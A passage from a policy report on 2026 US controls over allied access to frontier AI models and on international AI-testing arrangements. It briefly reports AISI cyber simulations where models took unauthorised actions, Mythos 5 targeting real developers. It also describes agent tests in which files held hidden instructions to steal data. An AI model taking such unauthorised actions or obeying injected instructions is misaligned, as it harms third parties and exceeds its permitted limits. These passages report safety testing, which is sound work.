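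After the letter, "trusted partner" meant in practice an employer the Commerce Department had approved, rather than a friendly country, which was the natural meaning for allied governments. A British engineer at an approved American power company could now use Mythos 5, but one doing the same job at a power company in Leeds could not.

Accounts of Mythos 5's return differ. Some date it to 26 June, and Bove wrote on 1 July that both models were available again to "their respective users". The official documents distinguish legal permission from actual access. In a third letter, dated 30 June and quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, including for deemed exports. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the American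 organisations approved on 26 June. It was still "coordinating" with the government over the other domestic and international members of Glasswing, so foreign partners were still waiting for access although the legal ban on foreigners had ended.

Not all allies waited long for access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5 by 25 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

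| Dates in 2026 | Model | Access in the United States | Access for allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | Some, including the British AISI; EU agreement in early June |
| 9–12 June | Fable 5 | Public | Public |
| 12–30 June | Fable 5 | None, because Anthropic could not separate users | None |
| 12–26 June | Mythos 5 | None | None |
| 26–30 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 approved organisations, including their foreign staff | None for organisations abroad |
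| From 1 July | Fable 5 | Public | Public |
| July | Mythos 5 | Approved organisations | Under negotiation; AISI had it by 25 July |
| From 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | A set of approved organisations | Not the AISI; reversal reported on 11 October |

When the models became available again, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, a large allocation of computing power, and its reports on hostile use before publication. These promises extended nearly two years of work with American agencies on testing before release. No US ally is known to have a similar list of written commitments.

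### The White House and the list of recipients

CNBC reported on 17 July that the White House wanted to approve each recipient of the most capable models, and that a new cybersecurity programme called Gold Eagle would give the government that power. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, presents the change as already in force for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. Quartz (2026) describes the administration as still "moving to take control", and Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic's Most Powerful* says only that approvals "could" become necessary. All three relied on the CNBC report, which was based on unnamed sources.

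The White House replied that participation was voluntary, which may have been legally accurate. But other developers had just seen Anthropic lose both its newest models for more than two weeks, which gave them a strong reason to take part. The safest conclusion is that the administration had gained great influence over the lists by midsummer, although no published rule gave it a veto.

Officials similarly went over the framework for testing models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August, but had no plans to publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There is good reason to keep some test questions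 secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them, but this does not justify secrecy about who may apply for access or how long a review should take.

American companies were confused as well. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described places in the "trusted partner" programme as perhaps among the most sought-after in corporate America. A hospital trust in Canada or a ministry in Tokyo had little chance of working out how to get on the list if well-connected American firms found it hard to understand.

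### The British testing dispute

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. The partners were all American organisations, and the British AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1. Six days earlier, in Sydney, the interior ministers of the Five Eyes countries had committed to "timely access" to frontier models.

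The reason became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Two days before the report, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British.

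Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations on the day of those launches, but the meeting did not prevent the dispute.

A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and described it as American policy for every new frontier model. As a formal policy it was almost certainly new, since the executive order that set up a government preview dated only from June. It also differed greatly from the practice of 2024, when the British and American institutes agreed in April to test advanced models jointly and share access to them. They published joint pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model that November and an OpenAI model in December.

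In September, the White House asked the companies to put American testing first, not to exclude the British permanently. No legal order has emerged, so it is better to avoid the word "ban", which some reports used. British work on American models also continued, and AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. The evaluation does not prove that AISI had early access, because testers can also examine a model after its release.

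British defenders lose their head start when testing happens late. If testers learn only on release day that a model is unusually good at attacking a certain kind of system, the National Cyber Security Centre cannot warn the owners of those systems before attackers have the model too.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays the newspaper's account that access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had resumed after private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), says only that American developers can give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. They are not required to do so, and British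 testing before release has always depended on their consent. Neither the companies nor the White House had confirmed the change when Reuters asked. No further restriction on the AISI has come to light since.

Narayan was due to argue the next day for tighter security at AI companies and against self-regulation, which the White House preferred at the time. So Britain regained access without first adopting the American position on regulation, which is mildly encouraging for other allies that disagree with Washington.

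### The administration's case

BIS defended the June order before Congress. According to S&P Global, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the risks of spreading the model. He said the government makes its own assessments and that CAISI is responsible for them.

The argument for a worldwide order is stronger than its critics usually acknowledge. A hostile intelligence service can gain access through other countries by stealing a password from a company in Denmark, setting up a business in Singapore or recruiting an employee in Canada. An order aimed only at China and Russia would therefore have been easy to evade. If Fable 5's safeguards had really been failing, a delay of several days while officials identified friendly countries could also have been harmful.

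But the same service can steal a password in Ohio or recruit an American. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, and the order did nothing about American citizens who might. Weak safeguards could be fixed, as Anthropic did with a new filter, and unknown users could be made to verify their identities, but the order required neither. It worked as an emergency stop mainly because Anthropic could not follow it precisely and had to switch everything off.

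The September argument, that the United States should secure its own systems first, is easier to defend. A government may reasonably want its own agencies to examine a product made in its country before foreign officials do. If the American tests take a week, the British lose little. But the White House published no time limit, so a short wait could become a long one without anyone deciding that it should.

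Supporters of limiting allies' access could cite the AISI's own record. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran 122 attempts at simulated cyber attacks with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the attempts. Mythos 5 even targeted real software developers. Even a loyal allied tester can therefore cause harm by accident. However, the official who spoke to Politico did not give this as a reason for limiting access. The AISI disclosed the incident itself and in October reported security improvements it had made since.

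Geoffrey Irving, the AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping a model from British testers removes a small risk but leaves the much larger risk that it will be stolen from its developer.

### The critics' case

More than 100 security experts signed a letter against the restrictions. The practical objection is that the restrictions weaken a common defence. Allies use much of the same software, so a flaw that a British or Japanese defender finds can be repaired in the United States too. Attackers can also enter an American company through a supplier abroad. While allied defenders lack the best tools, shared software and foreign suppliers are less well protected.

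A delay of a few weeks matters more if others catch up quickly. AISI estimated in the summer that leading open models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These figures support both sides of the argument over limiting access, because they show that the United States can hold a lead worth protecting, but only for months. An ally that waited from 1 September to 11 October for Mythos 5.1 lost almost six weeks, a large part of the time defenders had to prepare before anyone could get similar abilities.

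Anthropic objected more to how the government had acted than to the idea of control. It has said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It believed the June order did not meet that standard. It also warned that if one narrow weakness were enough to recall a model, developers could release almost nothing, because no company can yet build safeguards that nobody gets past.

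RUSI makes the broadest criticism, citing fragmentation, exclusion and capture. By fragmentation it means that each developer and each government sets its own levels of access. RUSI accepts that levels can be useful, for example when a developer gives vetted experts a version with fewer safeguards, but it wants whoever assigns them to be accountable. Those left out should be able to see the criteria and challenge the decision. RUSI contrasts the American preview, which had a classified threshold, with the EU's AI Act, which gives the European Commission's AI Office published powers to demand information and evaluate models. However, developers are reluctant to open their models to a regulator. An allied body without regulatory powers, such as the AISI, may get franker cooperation but has no legal claim to it.

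RUSI uses "exclusion" to mean the effect on everyone outside the United States. It expects more governments to fund their own models, as Europe has begun to do, or to depend on open ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore chose Qwen before the order, but other governments now have a stronger reason to do the same. An order meant to keep American AI capabilities from China could therefore win customers for Chinese developers. This is a forecast, and 18 days without Fable 5 may have been too few to change many purchasing plans.

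Capture is the risk that the government gains control over a company's commercial decisions because each company bargains alone. RUSI thinks a shared standard would make capture easier to resist. Anthropic's position in June fits this account fairly well. It had filed confidentially to go public, the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk, and its return to the market depended on a government letter. Two weeks later it promised the government more access. But Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had refused requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, so the company had not simply been doing what it was told. For allies, this means that the reliability of an American developer's promises depends on its relations with the White House.

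### What alliance membership was worth

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June gave no advantage to members of the Five Eyes or the G7. It treated a British intelligence officer the same as a Russian one, even though one of its two legal grounds concerned only a short list of hostile countries. The government had already distinguished between countries in its chip rule of January 2025, which favoured every member of the Five Eyes and the G7 besides the United States, but the department did not use that list or any other in the June order.

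The first exemptions, on 26 June, went to American organisations and their staff. For four days, a foreigner's access depended on their employer, regardless of nationality. Nationals of all countries regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, so the closest allies got it back no sooner than anyone else.

Britain got more access to the restricted models than most allies. It had Mythos Preview in the spring, Mythos 5 by late July, and permission for early testing again by October. But this is weak evidence that Five Eyes membership helped. Bloomberg has called Britain's AI Security Institute the best-funded government AI body in the world, and developers value its tests. Britain also had a minister who lobbied for access. If membership had been the reason, Australia, Canada and New Zealand should have received the same access, and there is no public record that they did. New Zealand's cyber agency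 did have access to some frontier models in June, apparently by dealing directly with the companies.

The British case also shows that past access gives a country little protection against losing access later. In June the AISI was helping Anthropic to test a model before its launch, but by September it could not get the next restricted one. No treaty had lapsed in between, and the 2024 agreement on sharing models did not prevent the change. As far as the reports show, Britain regained access because a minister persuaded the White House, and it would have to do so again if the White House changed its mind. Proposals for guaranteed access are meant to replace this reliance on persuasion with a firmer arrangement.

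## How do small groups compare with bilateral, regional and wider arrangements?

A government that wants more cooperation on AI security than the Five Eyes or AUKUS can offer can make an agreement with one partner, act through a regional body such as the European Union, or join a wider group. Two countries can usually agree fastest, and close allies can use the secret channels they already have. The EU has the strongest legal powers over AI developers. The widest bodies mostly share testing methods, training and principles. None of these arrangements guarantees a government access to an American model before its release.

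### Agreements between two countries

On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed the AI security partnership they had announced in May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will work on compatible security standards, so that each can recognise practices the other has approved. They will also share more information, and hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, what new risks they bring and how to test them.

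The promises of joint work are weaker, because the governments commit only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. A Canadian official can therefore expect to hear what the AISI has learned about a model, but is not assured of joining the team that tests the next one. The announcement also contains no commitment on access to models.

For sensitive reports, the two countries will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels". They therefore do not have to negotiate new rules or build new networks, and originator control still applies. In this respect, the bilateral partnership is an extension of the small group.

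The 2024 agreement between the British and American testing institutes is older and better known. According to the UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do research together and explore staff exchanges. They would share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Making sharing subject to contracts gives developers a good deal of influence. If a company's contract forbids one institute to pass on test data, the agreement doesn't give the other institute access to it.

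When AISI announced the agreement, it said the two sides would share access to models, which the official summary does not list. The institutes had planned a single joint test but soon evaluated two models together before release. But they depended on the developers' consent, and the memorandum recorded only intentions. The White House therefore broke no clear obligation in September 2026 when it asked companies to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had tested them.

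It is unclear how much of the 2024 agreement still operates. The two institutes have worked on the same models, including Fable 5, and Microsoft announced new testing agreements with both in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. But the institutes can examine the same model separately, so neither fact is evidence that they still share results.

Britain has added partners. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a May 2026 memorandum with the Australian AI Safety Institute that covers information on frontier models, good practice in testing, and research findings.

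Singapore and South Korea have used a bilateral project to answer a narrow technical question. In an earlier test with other countries, their institutes had seen that AI agents often mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the two institutes' follow-up, in which they gave agents 12 routine tasks, such as browsing the web and setting up a new employee, and looked for five categories of leak. These include failing to recognise that something like a password is sensitive and losing track of who will read what the agent writes. Both institutes wanted to study the problem, and they needed no treaty or secret intelligence to do so.

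Two countries can move quickly because nobody else has to approve the text of an agreement or its subject. They can also share secrets more easily, because officials have to judge the security of only one recipient and have fewer places to look if something leaks. In a larger group, the member with the weakest security tends to limit what everyone can receive.

Bilateral agreements are less practical when many countries need the same information. Ten countries would need 45 agreements to link every pair, and 27 countries would need 351. Information received under one agreement also can't automatically be shared under another. Suppose Australian testers find that a model is unusually good at attacking power station software, and tell the British. Canada has its own agreement with Britain, but the British may still need Australian consent before they warn the Canadians. Any country without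 a capable institute will probably struggle to find partners at all, since it has little to offer in return.

### The European Union's legal powers

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can compel the developer of a general-purpose AI model to let it examine the model. It can do this if the documents it has demanded from the developer are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law. It can also do so to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may request access through the developer's servers or by other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

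Under the Act, the Commission could enforce these powers only from 2 August 2026, too late for that spring's events. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Politico asked officials from eight national cyber security agencies in Europe about it. Only Germany's BSI confirmed it was in talks with the company, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The British were already testing the model, although they had no legal power to demand it.

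The main reason seems to be technical skill. Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so The Decoder rejects the idea that it was unwilling to cooperate. The AISI had £100 million of public money and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before launch. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but the previous autumn it had still been struggling to fill important posts because of rigid pay scales and a hiring process that took months. Developers are more likely to give early access to testers who can tell them something useful about their own product.

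Another weakness is that the EU's law is generally strongest once a product is on sale, whereas cyber defenders most need to see a model before then. Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the Act, explained that the EU had no power over Mythos Preview because Anthropic had not put it on the European market. However, EU guidelines also count a company's internal use of a model as putting it on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there.

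American orders could also conflict with European law. The June order's ban on foreign users would have applied even to an EU official with a legal right to inspect the models. A developer would then have to violate either the order or European law, or withdraw the model from Europe, as Anthropic in effect did when it switched Fable 5 off for everyone.

By early July the EU was still negotiating for access to Anthropic's Mythos. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it hoped to intensify those talks and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. An EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope of a regular dialogue on frontier models, chip supply and cyber security. Regnier added that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The EU's action plan on cyber security and AI, also from July, is a policy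 document and cannot by itself oblige an American company to hand over a model.

The EU's powers do not extend to intelligence. Its treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's intelligence analysis centre relies on what national services choose to send. So the AI Office might discover that a model is good at breaking into hospital networks, but it could not find out from intercepts whether a hostile service was using the model that way. A French or German service might know, but it would have to decide whether to tell 26 other governments, and any allied service that had supplied the information would have to agree to its being shared.

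In exchange, the EU covers all its members. The AI Act applies equally in Estonia, which belongs to none of the known intelligence circles around the Five Eyes, and in France, which belongs to several. On its own, a small member state could not make a large American developer answer its questions, but the developer has to take the whole European market seriously.

### The Quad and ASEAN

The Quad consists of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. It cooperates on cyber security and new technologies, but its best-known AI project, AI-ENGAGE, supports agricultural research. It has no permanent secretariat, so its work depends heavily on meetings between the four governments.

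The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics, with a later edition on generative AI. The guide advises governments and companies on using AI responsibly, but it does not set up an arrangement for exchanging threat reports or testing models together. ASEAN would find such an arrangement hard to agree on because it works by consensus and its 11 members have very different security ties. The Philippines is an American ally, Singapore tests AI with Britain and Japan, and seven members have joined the new AI organisation that China leads.

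### The network of testing institutes

The widest working arrangement for testing AI is a network with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name leaves out the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names.

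The network has published three joint tests. The first was a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, tested how well models' safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on the second test, also examines whether one AI model can reliably judge another's answers.

The third test, published in July 2025, was about agents. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a part on cyber security (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). In Singapore's part, two models worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden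 instruction to steal data. In a third group, an innocent request was vague or contained a trap, such as a password in a text the agent was supposed to post online.

The larger model passed an average of 46% of the tasks across the languages, and the smaller one passed 23%. In the previous exercise, where models only answered questions, the best results were around 99%, so agents seem to be harder to make safe than chatbots. But these figures do not measure how often agents cause harm, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use a tool. The testers ran each task only once per model and language, and say their main purpose was to improve methods.

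They also learned that automated marking is unreliable. Two further models judged the agents' behaviour, and human reviewers disagreed with them in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually more lenient than the human reviewers. This finding is useful to any government that plans to test AI cheaply, and a group of five English-speaking countries would have been less likely to make it.

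The members had different roles. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used published records to compare who designed each test with who ran the models. The institutes that led a test also ran it and built the tools for analysing it. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design without leading, and Kenya was the only one of them that ran no models.

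Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap". Kenya helped decide what the agents had to do, but it could not have repeated the test on its own using what the network gave it. National income does not fully explain the gap, because Canada has no documented model runs in any of the exercises either. Canada may have preferred to work on translation and analysis. Unlike Kenya, it can also hear about sensitive results through the Five Eyes.

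Another limit of the network is that members learn from one another how to test models, but each has to arrange its own access to them. In the cyber security part of the third test, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office evaluated two open-source models, which anyone can download. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) presents this as evidence of the office's expertise, and it does show that the office could run such tests. Nine months later, the EU was still a member of the network alongside Britain and the United States, but it had no access to Mythos Preview.

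The United States took no part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later joint test from the network. The network's members have since concentrated on guidance. In Seoul in July 2026 they completed their first best-practice document, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The document covers choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out everything a model can do and keeping records. This should help small institutes, which can reuse another institute's result only if they know how that institute obtained it.

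At the same time, the Canadian institute published a paper on what evaluators should disclose. It argues for as much openness as possible but recommends withholding test material on chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and details of how testers got past safeguards. That is sensible advice for anything public, but it means governments will have to exchange the results they care about most through another channel, and only some of the ten members share one.

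### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make AI's supply chains for critical minerals, chips, energy and data centres more secure. Early members included Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and India joined in February 2026. New Zealand has so far been invited only to observe.

The EU and several European governments joined an American partnership on AI in late June 2026. At the time, the same administration was still keeping the newest American models from them through the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. Axios interprets this as part of a more transactional approach to alliances, in which the White House asks how each partner can help the United States win the AI race.

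The Europeans' decision was still reasonable. The Netherlands and Germany make equipment that the American AI industry cannot easily replace, and membership in Pax Silica gives them some say over how the supply chain develops. Staying out would not have restored access to Mythos. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica and use American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't".

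But membership of Pax Silica gave no country a right to use the models. Britain, Japan and South Korea had been members for months when the June order cut off their access. The United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, Omran Sharaf, asked for trusted partners to be included in decisions about such controls, so that countries could apply similar standards, instead of "having something that gets imposed". Pax Silica would be a natural place to discuss these controls, since its members supply much of what frontier models run on. The G7 did discuss access that month. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) records that its leaders agreed to share data and impartial evaluations, but this too was a political promise.

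### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built an organization that, unlike the small groups, is open to any state. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

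Twelve founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) were Asian countries and ten were African (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus, Russia and Serbia also signed. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*). No Five Eyes country, EU member or NATO ally is among the 37 signatories. Kenya is the only country that belongs to both WAICO and the network of testing institutes.

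*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis by SESEC, a European standards office in China, describes how WAICO is meant to work. A Council of members makes decisions and can admit observers, and a Secretariat carries out the decisions. The organisation will train people in developing countries, connect those who need AI technology with those who can supply it, encourage open-source projects, and support the UN's work on AI. In July its leadership was not yet settled.

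These priorities have little to do with security as the Five Eyes use the word. WAICO's published aims do not include exchanging intelligence or providing early access to unreleased models, and an organisation that any state can join would be a poor place to exchange intelligence. Members may gain training and investment, but states can use Chinese open models without joining, since anyone can download them.

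The case for such a body is fairness. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres telling the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Xinhua is Chinese state media and had an interest in choosing that line, but the June order had just given it some force, since one department in Washington had switched off a product in every country at once. It is less clear that WAICO would make AI governance fairer. SESEC notes that most members have limited technology of their own, and asks whether the organisation will bring real diversity or spread Chinese standards.

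### A study that scores AI bodies from club to universal

Researchers in Beijing and Rio de Janeiro have tried to measure how WAICO differs from its rivals. Their draft paper, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), written a month before the signing, compares 15 international AI bodies and agreements. They used the founding documents to score each one on how widely it admits members, from 0 for a club to 1 for a universal body.

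They then calculated what each body cares about. They gave it 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles and combined five of them:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A text that fully emphasised rights and safety and ignored the rest would score −2, as the EU's AI Act does. The highest possible score is +3. A separate score from 0 to 5 measures a body's formal structure, with one point each for a published charter, a secretariat, its own budget, voting rules and a clear list of members.

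| Body or agreement | Breadth (0–1) | Orientation (−2 to +3) | Formal machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of testing institutes | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | 0.30 | −1.5 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |
| ASEAN guide | 0.33 | 0.0 | 2 |
| BRICS statement | 0.40 | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| WAICO, as proposed | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |

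WAICO combined universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. The only other case that did so was China's own 2023 initiative, a declaration rather than an organisation. Western-led bodies had narrower membership and put rights and safety first. The UN's bodies were open to all, but their emphasis fell between the two because they combined development with human rights. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second centre of AI governance is forming.

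The general pattern is convincing, but the exact scores should be treated with caution because they are the researchers' own judgements, and the researchers did not formally test whether other people would give the same ones. For instance, the network of institutes has members on five continents but scores lower for breadth than the AI Act, which is the law of one region. The researchers also compare WAICO's stated hopes with treaties and laws that governments had negotiated in detail.

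The researchers expected WAICO to attract mostly developing countries, set no political conditions for membership and overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly advanced economies founded in 2020. The list of 37 signatories fits all three predictions. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both groups. The score for formal machinery is already out of date, since WAICO now has a founding agreement, a list of members and plans for a secretariat.

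The study does not cover the Five Eyes, AUKUS or any bilateral agreement, and it does not measure how much members share. Its scale therefore helps explain which countries are likely to join a body, but not what they would receive, which a country also needs to know when choosing between arrangements.

### The arrangements side by side

Secrecy declines fairly steadily as membership widens. The Five Eyes routinely exchange secret reports, the network of institutes publishes most of what it does, and WAICO's members have no guarantee that a rival will not join later.

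Speed depends more on how much an agreement requires of its members than on how many members it has. WAICO's 29 founders went from proposal to signature in a year because they took on few demanding obligations. The EU took more than five years from proposing the AI Act to being able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Britain and the United States agreed their non-binding memorandum within five months of announcing their institutes.

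A larger group copes better when one member loses interest. If either country abandons a bilateral agreement, the work stops, whereas the other members of the network went ahead with their third test without the United States. The network still lost some of its value, because US companies make most frontier models.

Governments can join several arrangements at once. Britain belongs to most of those in the table, and uses the Five Eyes to share secrets, bilateral agreements to carry out testing and the wider network to spread its methods. Countries that belong only to the wider arrangements get access to the methods but not to the secrets.

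| Arrangement | What members share | How binding | Speed | Secrecy | Who can stop it | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes intelligence | Secret reports | Long-standing agreement; current text not public | Fast, because exchange is routine | Very high | The service that supplied the report | 5 countries |
| AUKUS Pillar II | Sensor data, military AI models, test results | Government agreements and export laws | Quick trials, slow delivery | High | Each partner, for its own technology | 3 countries |
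| UK–Canada partnership | Information on risks and testing; joint tests only under discussion | Political commitment | Quick to agree | High for sensitive reports | Either government | 2 countries |
| UK–US memorandum of 2024 | Testing methods and research; joint tests in 2024 | Statement of intentions | First joint test within eight months | Depends on contracts with developers | Either government or the developer | 2 countries |
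| EU AI Act | Developers' documents and the Commission's evaluations | Law, with fines | More than five years from proposal to enforcement | Protects company secrets; no intelligence | A developer that leaves the market, or a conflicting US order | 27 countries |
| ASEAN guide | Advice on responsible use | Voluntary | Slow, because members need consensus | None | Any member | 11 countries |
| Network of testing institutes | Testing methods and published results | Voluntary | Three tests in eight months; first guide after 20 months | Low | No single member; each can stay out | 9 countries and the EU |
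| Pax Silica | Plans for minerals, chips and other supplies | Political commitment | Grew within months | Mixed | Each member, for its own supplies | The US and selected partners, including the EU |
| WAICO | Training, research and technology | Founding agreement with few known duties | One year from proposal to signature | Low | The Council | 37 signatories; open to any state |

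## What are the risks of relying on a small closed group?

A country that relies on a small group for intelligence can lose it after a quarrel with the leading member, as New Zealand did in 1985. Ukraine, which depended on the United States without belonging to such a group, suffered a similar loss in 2025. Other members can also withhold material, and mistakes in shared reports pass from one partner to another. A closed group may give no warning of an accident inside a company, and the countries it leaves out will look for other suppliers. Few oversight bodies can check what happens to intelligence once it is shared abroad, so the public seldom learns how well these arrangements work.

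### Dependence on the leading member

The United States collects far more intelligence than any of its partners, so it can punish one of them by sending less. Under originator control, the other partners would need US permission to pass on the withheld intelligence.

New Zealand's Labour government, elected in 1984, refused to admit nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered ships. Early in 1985 it turned away the destroyer USS Buchanan because the US Navy would not confirm that the ship carried no nuclear weapons. Within days the United States cut "visible" intelligence and military ties with New Zealand, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to NZ*.

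Accounts differ on how much intelligence sharing New Zealand lost. The Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* describes a complete end to it, but Time's *A Rise in the Temperature*, written during the dispute, listed only "some intelligence sharing" among the cuts. The best-sourced account, Filer's *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (2019), describes a large reduction, drawing on a draft history by the first director of the GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency. The NSA asked the other Five Eyes members to remove American content from what they gave New Zealand, and the GCSB lost its place at an allied conference on signals intelligence in the Far East. Some people in Washington wanted to cut all intelligence ties, but the NSA's director, Lincoln Faurer, argued against damaging the five-nation arrangement.

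New Zealand kept supplying its partners with intelligence. In the year to 1986 its station at Tangimoana intercepted 165,174 messages from targets that included France, the Soviet Union and Japan, some of which were of little direct interest to New Zealand. After French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland in July 1985, the GCSB asked the NSA and its British counterpart to monitor telephones in Paris, so the agencies were evidently still in contact five months into the suspension. *Nuclear-free New Zealand*, an entry in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, also describes the GCSB as working within the five-nation network throughout.

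It is hard to tell what New Zealand missed. The GCSB had no advance warning of the bombing or of the 1987 coup in Fiji, but there is no evidence that full American sharing would have provided one. The political effect is clearer. In a December 1985 newspaper report (archived by Papers Past), an American defence official explained the wider aim: "we want to remind allies that a treaty is a treaty." New Zealand made the ban law anyway. It also gave the GCSB more money and staff, and in 1987 decided to build a satellite interception station at Waihopai, partly to depend less on others.

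Full cooperation between the United States and New Zealand took decades to return. A leaked American cable dated the restoration of intelligence ties to August 2009. The US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, visited New Zealand in 2012 to announce that military and intelligence cooperation would resume, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear-free New Zealand after Panetta comes calling* (2012).

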